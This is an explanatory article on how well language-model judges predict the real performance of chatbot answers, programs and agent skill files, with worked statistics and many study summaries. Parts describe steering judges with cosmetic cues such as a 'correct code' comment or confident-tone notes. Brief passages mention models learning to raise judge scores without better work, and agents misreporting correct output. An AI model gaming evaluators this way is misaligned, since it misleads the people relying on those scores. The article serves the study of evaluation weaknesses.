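# When language-model judges can and cannot predict how a text, program or plan will perform

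## What a language-model judge is and what can be asked of it

A language-model judge is a large language model that reads a piece of work and returns a verdict, which can be a score, a choice between two candidates, or a yes or no. The piece of work, called the artefact, can be a chatbot's answer, a computer program, a research proposal or a document of instructions for an AI agent. Developers use judges to compare models, label data, pick the best of several drafts and supply the reward when they train new models. In many of these uses the verdict stands in for the outcome, which is slower and more expensive to measure. The outcome might be whether a program passes its tests, whether an experiment works or whether an argument changes anyone's mind. How well the verdict stands in for the outcome has to be measured, and it varies a great deal between kinds of artefact.

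### How a judge works

Nearly every judge is a general-purpose model with a prompt written for the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies that used a language-model judge. Of these, 132 used prompting and only 10 trained the judge further for its task. The prompt contains the task, the artefact and instructions for the verdict, usually with a rubric, which lists the criteria the judge should apply.

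Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe a common arrangement. The developer calls the judge once for each criterion. The judge writes a short critique and then answers true or false. Each criterion carries a weight, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. (Faults can carry negative weights, so they pull the score down without changing the maximum.)

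In an invented example, a telephone company wants a help page that tells customers how to reset their router. The rubric gives 5 points for naming the right button, 3 for saying how long to hold it down, and 2 for warning that the reset erases the wifi password. A page that meets only the first and last criteria scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7.

The developer could instead ask for a rating from 0 to 10 on each criterion, ask for the verdict before the critique, or put all the criteria into one call. These choices change the results, sometimes by a lot. For that reason, *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, treats the judge as the combination of model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings (how the model picks its next word) and acceptance threshold, so validating one combination does not validate another.

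The other main choice is whether to score artefacts singly or compare them. In pairwise judging, the prompt holds two artefacts, and the judge picks one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off. Single scores can miss small differences between artefacts, and they tend to shift when the judge model changes. Comparisons are steadier, but their number grows quickly, from 45 pairs for ten help pages to 4,950 for a hundred. Pairwise judging also introduces position bias, a tendency to pick whichever artefact comes first (or second) in the prompt. The usual remedy is to run each pair in both orders and count a win only when the same artefact wins twice.

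A developer can also put a reference answer in the judge's prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrong solutions to ten maths questions. With the plain prompt, it accepted a wrong solution in 14 of 20 trials, including for some problems it could solve unaided. When the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had first produced separately, that fell to 3 of 20.

### Where the practice came from

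The same 2023 paper made the method popular. Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 picked the same answer as a human 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two humans.

A judge is attractive if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, costs a small fraction as much and gives written reasons. Li and colleagues found 7 medical studies that used a language-model judge in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

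Human preference was a sensible target for MT-Bench. If the aim is a chatbot whose answers people like, their preference is close to the outcome itself. A similar rate of agreement with humans is weaker evidence for a judge of programs or plans, because even an expert reader's approval is only a guess about what will happen.

### Three questions about one judge

Suppose the telephone company has five versions of its help page. It runs the judge on them twice and asks its support staff to rate them on the same scale. It then shows each version to a random group of customers and counts how many get their router working without phoning support. The numbers are invented.

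| Page | Judge, first run | Judge, second run | Support staff | Customers who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 52% |
| B | 8 | 8 | 7 | 71% |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 48% |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 66% |
| E | 3 | 3 | 4 | 58% |

The judge is perfectly reliable, meaning that it gives the same results each time. Its agreement with human raters is also close, with only B and C changing places. But it has no predictive validity here, because its scores don't forecast how the pages will perform. The page it ranks first comes fourth with customers, and the page it ranks fourth comes second.

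These results could have an ordinary cause. Perhaps the judge and the staff both rate complete, tidy pages highly, while most customers get stuck because a software update has moved the reset option to another menu, and only B and D describe it in words that still fit. The judge and the staff would then agree because neither accounts for the menu change.

The distinction between reliability and validity comes from measurement theory, the branch of social science concerned with whether a test measures what it should. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. Random error, which makes a score vary from one run to the next, is a problem of reliability. Systematic error, which pushes scores in the same wrong direction every time, is a problem of validity, and repeating the measurement does not expose it. They point out that early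 work on judges mostly established convergent validity, meaning correlation with another accepted measure, and that this measure was human ratings. But researchers define rating criteria such as "fluency" differently from study to study, or leave them undefined, and often give raters vague instructions.

### The measures

Cohen's kappa is the standard measure of agreement on categories. It takes the raw agreement rate and removes what two raters would reach by chance:

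κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a judge and a support manager mark the same 100 help pages as pass or fail, and each passes 90. They both pass 82 pages, both fail 2 and split on 16, so they agree on 84%. But two raters who each pass 90% of pages at random would agree on average on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The 84% agreement comes almost entirely from both raters passing nearly everything. Li and colleagues report a less extreme real case, with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

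For scores, the usual measure is Spearman correlation (ρ), which compares two rankings. It runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order). With n items and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

In the table, the judge's and the staff's rankings differ by one place on B and one place on C, so the squared differences sum to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The judge's and the customers' rankings differ by 3, 1, 2, 2 and 2 places, so the squared differences sum to 22 and ρ = 1 − 132/120 = −0.1.

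Measured agreement is often well below 0.9. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 between the quality ratings that 17 small open-weight models and eight human raters gave 1,600 news summaries. With only the larger models and the three expert raters, the correlation rose to 0.69. Agreement therefore depends heavily on which humans the models are compared with.

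Correlation does not depend on the level of the scores. A judge that marks every page two points below the staff has a ρ of 1, even though it never gives the same score as they do. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore requires first a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores and then a kappa close to the kappa between humans, which was 0.80 on its data.

R-squared (R²) measures how much of the variation in outcomes a set of forecasts accounts for. It is 1 minus the sum of squared forecast errors divided by the sum of squared distances from the average. The five success rates average 59%, and their squared distances from it sum to 364. If an experienced technician forecasts 55, 68, 50, 62 and 60, the squared errors sum to 42, and R² is 1 − 42/364 = 0.88. R² is negative when the forecasts are worse than naming the average every time. The judge's scores, turned into forecasts by the best-fitting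 straight line, give an R² of about zero. For a straight-line fit, R² is the square of the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, so a correlation of 0.37 accounts for 14% of the variation.

A judge that accepts or rejects artefacts needs two measures of accuracy: sensitivity, the share of good artefacts it accepts, and specificity, the share of bad ones it rejects. Suppose 40 of 100 help pages work. The judge accepts 36 of those 40 (sensitivity 0.90) and rejects 24 of the 60 that don't work (specificity 0.40). It accepts 72 pages in total, and half of them work. The share of accepted pages that work also depends on the base rate, which is the share of artefacts that are good before judging. If only 10 pages in 100 work, the same judge accepts 9 good pages and 54 bad ones, so an accepted page has a one in seven chance of working.

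Design choices can raise sensitivity while lowering specificity, or the reverse, and a single accuracy figure may not show the change. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for the verdict before the critique raised sensitivity and lowered specificity, because the judge returned "true" more often.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest test of reliability and agreement so far. It covers about 541,000 judgements by 21 models from nine providers, including the leading models of April 2026, on three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

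On MT-Bench, raw agreement with the human labels ran from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51, with a gap of 33 to 41 points for every judge. Chance agreement, which is Norman and colleagues' explanation, can't explain all of this gap. With three possible labels and chance agreement of one third, 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78. But the raw figure leaves out every comparison that humans called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Zheng and colleagues' original numbers are consistent with this. GPT-4's agreement with humans fell from 85% to 66% when ties were counted, and 66% gives a kappa of 0.49. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from disagreement between judges and people on close calls. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the gap averaged only about 10 points.

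Rankings of the judges did not carry over from one benchmark to another. In the paper's table of ranks, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places, from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, although the abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Some of this is noise, because the 21 judges' scores on MT-Bench span only 13.5 points of kappa, so a tiny difference moves a judge several places. On JudgeBench the scores are spread over 60 points. But the benchmarks also measure different things, and how well a judge predicts which answer people like is a poor guide to how well it spots the correct one.

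Repeatability does not make a judge useful, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, scoring 0.992 where 1 means identical verdicts on every run. It also had the worst position bias. When each pair is shown in both orders, each position should win half the time; for Qwen the share was off by 19 points. On JudgeBench, swapping the two answers reversed its verdict in 37% of cases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same combination in milder form.

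Other work finds the same pattern with different methods. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges graded legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. They agreed with each other far more than the three human annotators did, but the best judge's correlation with the human ranking was only 0.33. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on small edits to a text. They scored 0.945 for staying consistent when an edit kept the meaning and 0.319 for responding when an edit changed it.

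Norman and colleagues found little verbosity bias, the tendency to favour longer answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had fooled two of their three judges 91% of the time by padding a list with a reworded copy of itself. The two studies measured the bias differently, and Norman and colleagues used a single rubric, so their result is encouraging for one common set-up but doesn't prove that the bias has gone. They also switched off or restricted the built-in reasoning of the models that had it, and judges that reason at length before answering may behave differently.

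From these results they derive a minimum protocol for anyone about to deploy a judge:

1. Report kappa, or a similar chance-corrected figure, next to raw agreement, and treat it as the headline number.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times on the same items, with stored answers switched off.
4. Test on at least two benchmarks, one built on preferences and one on correctness.
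5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

This advice is sound, and many published judges would not meet it. But all five steps compare the judge with existing labels or with itself, so a team could complete them without anyone ever using the artefacts the judge will grade. The router judge in the table could pass every step that applies to it.

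### When the outcome is the test

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) are among the few who ask the third question directly, in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*. They had a judge score 60 sales chats from a Chinese matchmaking platform on seven criteria, then compared the scores with whether the customer paid. The overall score had a Spearman correlation of 0.27 with purchase. The scores for drawing out the customer's needs (0.37) and for pacing (0.35) correlated more strongly, while the score for remembering earlier parts of the chat had almost no correlation with purchase (0.02). Purchase data can also be used to correct such scores. Giving pacing more weight and memory none raised the overall correlation to 0.35, though the new weights were tested partly on the same chats used to choose them.

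The sample is small, and the judge read the whole of each chat, including the customer's replies, so an eager buyer may have made the seller look skilful. So 0.27 is more a description of finished chats than a forecast. Chen and colleagues attribute the zero for memory to the rubric rather than the judge, but they can't really know this because nobody checked the judge's scores against human ones.

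Zhang and colleagues offer a different kind of outcome, the quality of a model trained on the judge's scores. With a mid-sized open model as judge, ratings from 0 to 10 matched the reference labels less often than true-or-false verdicts did, in all four settings they tested. The ratings still produced the better trained model in seven of eight comparisons. Their explanation is that training learns from differences between answers, and a ten-point scale separates answers that true-or-false leaves tied. The less accurate judge was the more useful one. (A larger judge did the final grading, so even this outcome is partly a matter of opinion.)

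### What is not on the page

A judge works from text, but the outcome usually also depends on other things, including the user. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) studied AI comments on the essays of students learning English. Teachers rated the comments highly, and students gave more likes than dislikes, but their reactions did not overlap significantly when compared comment by comment. A review of AI tutoring, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), concludes that high scores for teaching quality are not enough by themselves, because the benefit also depends on how the learner engages.

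Performance can also depend on the environment. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) ran AI agents with and without skill files, the instruction documents an agent loads for a kind of task. Across 947 paired runs, the files improved results on average, but some made results worse by sending the agent on detours, leaving it with half-finished work or clashing with the particular software running it. According to the paper, a scan of the document would have missed these cases.

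Some of what decides the outcome also happens after the judge has read the text. The router's menu changes, or the data for a planned experiment turn out to be too noisy. If the same help page works for 52% of customers one month and 60% the next, even a perfect reading of the page can't explain the difference. This limits predictive validity, much more for a sales chat than for a short program with fixed inputs. The text of such a program contains nearly everything that decides whether it passes its tests, so a wrong verdict on it is mostly due to misreading.

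## Cosmetic edits that change scores but not performance

Comments and variable names don't affect what a program does when it runs. A researcher can therefore edit them and show a judge both versions. Because the two versions behave identically, any difference in the verdicts beyond the judge's ordinary run-to-run noise comes from appearance. Comparing scores with outcomes on ordinary programs can't isolate this effect, because tidy programs may also be better programs.

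An edit meant to be cosmetic must leave performance unchanged, which is easy to ensure for a code comment but hard for prose. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* used a model to pad scientific claims with filler such as "as is well known". For 67% of the first 46 padded sentences, most annotators said that one version claimed more than the other.

The researcher also has to edit both working and failing artefacts. If adding a comment makes a judge accept more of both, the judge has only become more lenient, but a test on working programs alone would make it look more accurate.

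### Six edits to 2,000 programs

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 beginners' contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each. They stripped out the original comments and then made six edits, one at a time:

- a comment reading "correct code"
- a comment crediting the program to an expert
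- a comment crediting it to a novice
- two or three comments that misdescribe what the code does
- 24 random letters in place of each variable name
- an extra function that the program never calls

The six judges, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 and early 2025. Each read the task and the program, reasoned step by step and answered "correct" or "incorrect". These are GPT-4o's results on Python:

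| Edit | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 47.8 |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 43.2 |
| Expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 45.4 |
| Random names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 42.7 |
| Unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 44.9 |
| Novice author | 79.6% | 29.0% | 50.6 |
| Misleading comments | 60.5% | 17.5% | 43.0 |

Every edit except the expert's credit clearly moved GPT-4o's acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs in the same direction, and the gap between the two rates changed much less. GPT-4o became more lenient or stricter, but it separated correct programs from wrong ones about as well as before. With Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the "correct code" comment raised acceptance of correct Python programs from 49% to 83% and acceptance of wrong ones from 17% to 42%. Llama's overall accuracy rose from 66% to 71% because it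 had been too strict without the comment.

A uniform shift like this does little harm to a ranking if every artefact carries the same edit, but in practice the edits differ. GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of the correct programs with misleading comments and 49% of the wrong programs labelled "correct code", so the gap in acceptance rates between correct and wrong programs shrinks from 48 points to under 12 when those two groups are compared.

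Averaged over all judges and languages, the "correct code" comment changed acceptance rates the most, raising them by about 16 points. Misleading comments changed them by 15.3 points, nearly always downwards. The novice comment changed them by 5.6 points, random names by 4.3, and the unused function by 3.1 in no consistent direction. Crediting an expert had little effect, which is surprising because the expert comments also vouched for the code.

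These are net shifts, so a small one can hide many changed verdicts. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) gives an example from a related task, writing formal checks for chip designs. Replacing names in the design with neutral ones raised one model's accuracy by 9.8 points, yet it then failed 19.5% of the items it had previously got right. Names can mislead a model as well as help it, and replacing them removes both effects.

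Moon and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on programs with more unused functions added. Adding eight made the programs five to six times as long. The judge then accepted 53% of wrong programs, up from 37%, and 89% of correct ones, up from 80%, so in this test it did get worse at telling them apart.

The same judge was then asked to write test cases and reason through them before answering, without running any code. Misleading comments now changed its acceptance rates by about 3 points, compared with 11 to 13 before. The "correct code" comment still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8 points and of wrong ones by 7. The judge's accuracy on the unedited programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

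Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust, partly because misleading comments moved Llama 3.1 70B by 19.1 points and the 8B version by only 11.7. This comparison is weak because the 8B model accepted just 12% of correct Python programs before any edit, so it had little room to fall.

### One wrong program and one right one

Two of the printed cases show how a verdict can change. In the first, a house has one socket, each power strip turns one socket into A sockets, and the program must find the minimum number of strips needed to get at least B sockets. The program under review is right when B is at least A, but otherwise it prints 0. For example, if A is 4 and B is 3, it prints 0, but the correct answer is 1.

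The judge found this fault and rejected the program. When "correct code" was added at the top, the judge still wrote that the output should logically be 1, but it accepted the program. It also accepted the version with random variable names, this time describing the 0 as correct.

The second program calculates how long a group of people needs to travel through six cities, using five kinds of vehicle with limited room. One vehicle of each kind leaves every minute. The answer is the number of loads the smallest vehicle needs, plus 4. The program computes this as the number of loads, minus 1, plus 5.

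A language-model judge accepted a correct program that subtracts 1 and then adds 5. After a comment was added saying that a novice had written the code, the judge rejected the program, claiming that it should add 4 instead. The judge made the same false correction when the only change was an unused function for computing factorials. Moon and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate how such errors can happen, so they don't show how often the errors occur.

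### Notes beside untouched code

A judge often sees information about an artefact as well as the artefact itself. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) changed only short notes in the prompt, not the code. They used 5,352 pairs of candidates from an existing benchmark on writing code, repairing code and writing tests. Each pair has one right and one wrong candidate, established by running code or comparing with a known output. Eleven kinds of note described the first candidate, for instance as a "refined revision" of the other, as more detailed, or as confident in tone. The right candidate came first in one set of trials and second in another, so each note was tested with both right and wrong candidates.

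These are the results on code writing for two small open models from Alibaba:

| Judge | Note about the first program | Picks it when it is right | Picks it when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 67.5% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Refined revision | 76.7% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Longer, more detailed | 57.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | None | 61.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Confident tone | 92.6% | 91.6% |
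| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Longer, more detailed | 30.4% | 27.9% |

As in Moon and colleagues' data, the notes shifted Qwen3-4B's leaning but changed its ability to tell right from wrong only modestly, if at all. It returned a usable verdict in only 49% of these cases, and the percentages exclude the rest. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B could hardly tell the programs apart even without the notes, and the notes determined nearly all of its verdicts. The confident-tone note also made this model look more dependable, because two runs on the same pair gave the same verdict 86% of the time with the note, compared with 59% without one.

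Zhao and colleagues report similar effects for a GPT model whose version they do not name, but those results need an explanation before anyone relies on them. For all eleven notes and all three tasks, the change in GPT's overall accuracy equals the change in Qwen3-4B's to two decimal places, and two separate models would not produce 33 identical differences. Without the GPT results, the audit covers only small judges. Moon and colleagues tested old ones, so neither study provides much evidence about the strongest judges now in use.

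### The wording of the rubric

The rubric can also influence a verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rubric's wording predicts the verdict without the response. They started from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, each with criteria written by clinicians. Four small models answered, and a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, marked each criterion as met or not met. Bagaria and colleagues then trained a simple text classifier to predict the judge's mark from the words of the criterion alone.

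The classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its sensitivity and specificity) was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had answered, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Criteria that the judge marked as unmet tended to be longer and to contain words such as "not" and "fail".

This does not yet show a fault in the judge, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Anyone could guess that a weak model will fail "gives the correct starting dose" more often than "suggests seeing a doctor".

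Bagaria and colleagues recognised this and ran two further tests. In the first, they kept the criterion and had another model write one response that met it and one that broke it. Across 493 such pairs, the judge gave the right verdict on both responses in 37.7%, got both the wrong way round in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Random guessing would get both right in 25%. The judge's verdicts therefore depended partly on the responses but were often wrong, though some of the responses may not have met or broken the criterion as they were supposed to.

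The second test kept the response and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for one answering model and 32.2% for another. This result is harder to interpret, because an unchanged verdict can be correct. If the criterion is "recommends aspirin" and its reverse is "recommends against aspirin", a response that never mentions aspirin meets neither. Most of the unchanged verdicts were of this kind, where the judge marked both versions as unmet.

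A strong effect of rubric wording would mainly distort comparisons between tasks, where a project could score lower merely because someone phrased its rubric in negatives. Judges score answers to the same question against the same criteria, so the wording alone can't rank one above another.

### When appearance is a fair guide

Stronger judges seem to be less easily swayed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared eight judges on deliberately tricky answer pairs. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the verdicts of the weakest judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but only 12% to 15% for four releases of the stronger MiniMax M2. Verbosity bias, measured by adding a fixed string of harmless padding, also fell from 0.547 to about 0.13. Norman and colleagues' finding of near-zero verbosity bias is consistent with this.

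In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, cosmetic edits to scientific claims rarely changed the judges' verdicts. Reformatting a claim flipped 3% of verdicts, changing its register flipped 5%, and reordering its words flipped 8%. But the judges also missed most changes in meaning, and deleting a hedge such as "may" flipped only 21% of verdicts.

A judge that can't settle a case by following the code does better to rely on appearance than to guess. The same paper reports that a classifier given only surface features, such as length, could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. For the human votes in MT-Bench, the figure was 67.4%. Surface features and quality often have a common cause, since a programmer who is careful with names and comments may well be careful with the logic too.

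Suppose that 50 of 100 programs have comments and 35 of those work, while only 20 of the 50 without comments do. A judge that accepts only programs with comments is right about 65 of the 100. If a model then adds comments to every program, the same judge accepts all 100 and is right about 55, although no program behaves differently.

Judging quality by a surface cue such as length stops working when the link between the cue and quality changes, and the link can even reverse. RewardBench requires the preferred answer in one part of the benchmark to be no longer than the rejected one, to remove the advantage of long answers. As a result, the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge that favours length would do worse than chance.

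The value of a cue also depends on the user. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of 13 judges with those of developers using AI coding tools. In chat, the judges favoured longer explanations of code, while the developers favoured shorter ones. The best judges matched the developers' choices only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance, even after Mittal and colleagues discarded cases where swapping the order of the options changed the verdict.

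A cosmetic cue is least reliable when it takes no effort to produce and the writer gains from a high score. Anyone can type "correct code" above a program. A model trained on a judge's scores can also learn to produce whatever raises them, whether or not the work improves. The cue can fail even when no one is cheating. If a model polishes every program or skill file into the same confident style, a judge can no longer tell from the style how much care went into the original.

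## Instruction files for AI agents

The text of a skill file leaves out much of what determines whether it helps an agent. Even if the instructions are clear, complete and correct, the agent may not open the file, may follow it badly or may not need it.

### How an agent finds and loads a skill file

The main document, normally named SKILL.md, starts with a name and a short description, followed by instructions. Its folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and examples. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and other agent products accept this format, and people share these files widely. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) gathered 34,198 of them from public repositories for *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*.

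An agent loads these files in stages. At first it has only their names and descriptions. When a request comes in, it opens the instructions in a file only if it decides that the file applies. It reads the scripts and reference documents later, if the instructions call for them. This lets an agent have dozens of files available without filling up its context (the text it can work with at one time), but it has to choose among them based on a sentence or two about each.

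Liu and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must find the days when rivers flooded at certain US measuring stations. The task comes with three skill files. One explains how to download water levels, another gives the web address of the official flood thresholds, and the third contains code for counting the flood days. Together they nearly spell out the solution. Most public skill files are far less specific, because their writers didn't have one task in mind.

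Instruction files help mainly by making the agent's procedure more reliable. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) labelled a sample of agent runs by what stored experience, such as a skill file, had contributed. In 65.7% of the runs with a skill file, the file gave the agent a more reliable sequence of set-up steps, tools and checks, while in only 4.5% it supplied a missing fact. To predict whether a file will help, a judge would therefore have to estimate how the agent behaves without it, which the file does not describe.

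### Measuring lift

Researchers measure what an instruction file contributes by running each task with the file and again without it, keeping the model, workspace and grading the same. The difference in results is called the lift. The success rate with the file isn't enough on its own, because the agent might have succeeded without it.

Suppose the telephone company writes a skill file on issuing refunds. Its agent handles 8 of 10 requests correctly with the file and 5 of 10 without it, so the lift is 0.3. The company then switches to a stronger model, which handles 8 of 10 correctly without the file. The lift is now close to zero, although the file hasn't changed.

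The largest comparison of judge scores with lift is in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, which a team at the chip maker NVIDIA published in August 2026. Their test system, ACES, can keep other skill files in the workspace in both conditions, so that the agent still has to pick the right one. It grades every run on six measures from 0 to 1. The composite lift is the average of the six differences:

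| Measure | Graded by | Mean lift |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the final answer | Language model | 0.14 |
| Whether the whole run reached the goal | Language model | 0.22 |
| Share of the expected steps taken | Language model | 0.30 |
| Opening the file, running its script, recovering from errors | Fixed rules | 0.33 |
| Few wasted file reads and tool calls | Fixed rules | 0.28 |
| No unsafe actions | Fixed rules | 0.02 |

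These averages come from the study's 947 paired runs, which covered 58 files and four harnesses (the software that runs an agent and gives it tools). The composite score averaged 0.746 with the file and 0.533 without it, a lift of 0.2134. The score was higher with the file in 689 pairs, the same in 171 and lower in 87.

The composite overstates how much the files improved results. The fourth measure automatically favours runs with the file, because an agent without the file can't open it. The two measures of outcome, accuracy and reaching the goal, contribute only 0.06 of the 0.2134. The NVIDIA team therefore also report the average of those two measures, which is 0.18. Even this may be slightly high, because one of the five questions used to score accuracy is whether the agent identified the correct skill.

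### Judge scores and lift in 62 files

Before running anything, the team scanned 145 files from company repositories and public catalogues in two ways. The first was a set of about 50 fixed rules, which check for things like a description of suitable length or a section on limitations. The second was a language-model judge, which scored each file from 0 to 10 on these criteria:

- whether the description makes the purpose clear in one reading
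- whether the instructions are specific, ordered and possible to carry out
- whether the examples cover the requests an agent will meet
- whether the document covers its scripts, inputs and expected results
- whether it states the limits of its scope
- whether the tone is direct and free of marketing
- whether a realistic request would lead an agent to the file
- whether the workflow includes error paths and cleaning up
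- whether it describes specific failures and what to do about them

A tenth criterion, on whether the judge's impression fits the structural checks, applied only to files with scripts or reference material.

With a pass mark of 70 out of 100, 94.5% of files passed the structural rules and 86.2% passed the judge, but the two sets of scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.14. Some files had every required field but vague instructions, while others had detailed instructions but were missing fields.

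For 62 files, the team could compare the scans with composite lift. The correlation with lift was −0.027 for the judge's score (95% interval −0.27 to 0.22) and −0.018 for the structural score. Files that the judge rated highly helped agents no more than the others did. The interval for the judge's score allows a weak relationship in either direction but rules out a strong one in this sample.

Several features of the study could have hidden a relationship. None of the judge's criteria covers whether the instructions are correct, or whether an agent would do worse without them. A model asked directly to predict lift might have done better, but the study did not test this. Each file also had its own tasks, so a plain file for a job that agents usually get wrong could easily produce more lift than an excellent file for a job they already do well.

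The harness mattered a great deal too. Mean lift was 0.36 with OpenCode, 0.29 with Claude Code, 0.13 with Codex and 0.09 with Terminus-2, and the team did not test every file on all four. A file's average therefore depends partly on where they happened to run it. (There is also an unexplained mismatch in the numbers, since the paper lists only 58 files with scored pairs but correlates 62.)

Language models graded three of the six live measures, including both measures of outcome, and the team did not check their grades against human grades or against each other. These graders had an easier job than the judge of the document, because they could compare a finished run with a reference answer. If they were still often wrong, their errors would make any true correlation look weaker than it is.

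In one case, the graders missed a leaked password. A public skill file for cleaning up agent transcripts had scored 89 out of 100 in the scan. When an agent used it, the file's script left a fake password, planted as a test, in an intermediate file, and the agent removed the password only from the final version. The graders gave full marks for accuracy and for reaching the goal, but a separate check of the intermediate files found the leak.

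### Failures that the text does not show

*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* lists five ways in which a file can pass every scan and still fail in use:

- The agent never finds the file when a user asks a relevant question.
- The agent reads it but runs the wrong script, or the right script with the wrong settings.
- The script produces correct output and the agent misreports it.
- The file conflicts with another skill file in the same workspace.
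- An update to the model changes how the agent interprets the instructions.

A careful reader could guess at some of these failures. A vague description makes the first more likely, and the judge's criterion about realistic requests is meant to catch it. But each also depends on something outside the file, such as the model or other files.

Liu and colleagues measured how much the first failure lowers an agent's success rate. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a public benchmark that pairs tasks with skill files written by people. The model succeeded on 35.4% of runs without any skill files and on 55.4% when told to load all the relevant ones. When left to decide for itself, it loaded all the relevant files in only 49% of runs, and its success rate fell to 51.2%. When Liu and colleagues added unrelated files, it loaded all the relevant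 ones in 31% of runs and succeeded on 43.5%. The relevant files were word for word the same in all three conditions that included them, but the improvement over having no files ranged from 20 points down to 8.

The NVIDIA team saw something similar in a side test with five files. With the right file available, the agent's pass rate was 0.725 when it saw only that file and 0.55 when it had fifty to choose from. As Jiang and colleagues enlarged the pool from 5 files to 100, the share of opened files that were the intended ones fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. But task success held up when they filled the pool with similar-looking files, and they found that an agent can succeed with a related file or fail with the right one. So even a judge that could predict which file an agent will open could not reliably predict success from that alone.

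### A score taken from inside the model

In the same month as the NVIDIA study, *SkillEval* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported correlations of 0.779 to 0.787 between its scores and lift. It also scored files without running them, but it took the scores from a model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes a text, rather than asking the model for a verdict.

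They scored six properties this way: a clear statement of when to use the file, consistency between description and instructions, technical detail, a complete workflow, explicit inputs and outputs, and guidance on failures. (A seventh, valid formatting, needed only fixed rules.) For each property, the method has five steps:

1. Collect pairs of files, one strong and one weak in that property. Some weak files came from the web or from a language model. Han and colleagues made others by damaging a strong file, for example by replacing exact commands with general advice.
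2. Feed each file to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, and record the numbers at one of its middle layers. For most properties, average them over the relevant part of the file.
3. Subtract the weak file's numbers from the strong file's. Remove the part of the difference that tracks document length.
4. Average the differences over all the pairs and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction in the model's internal space that points from weak files towards strong ones.
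5. Score a new file by how far its own numbers lie along that direction, in standard deviations from the average of the training files.

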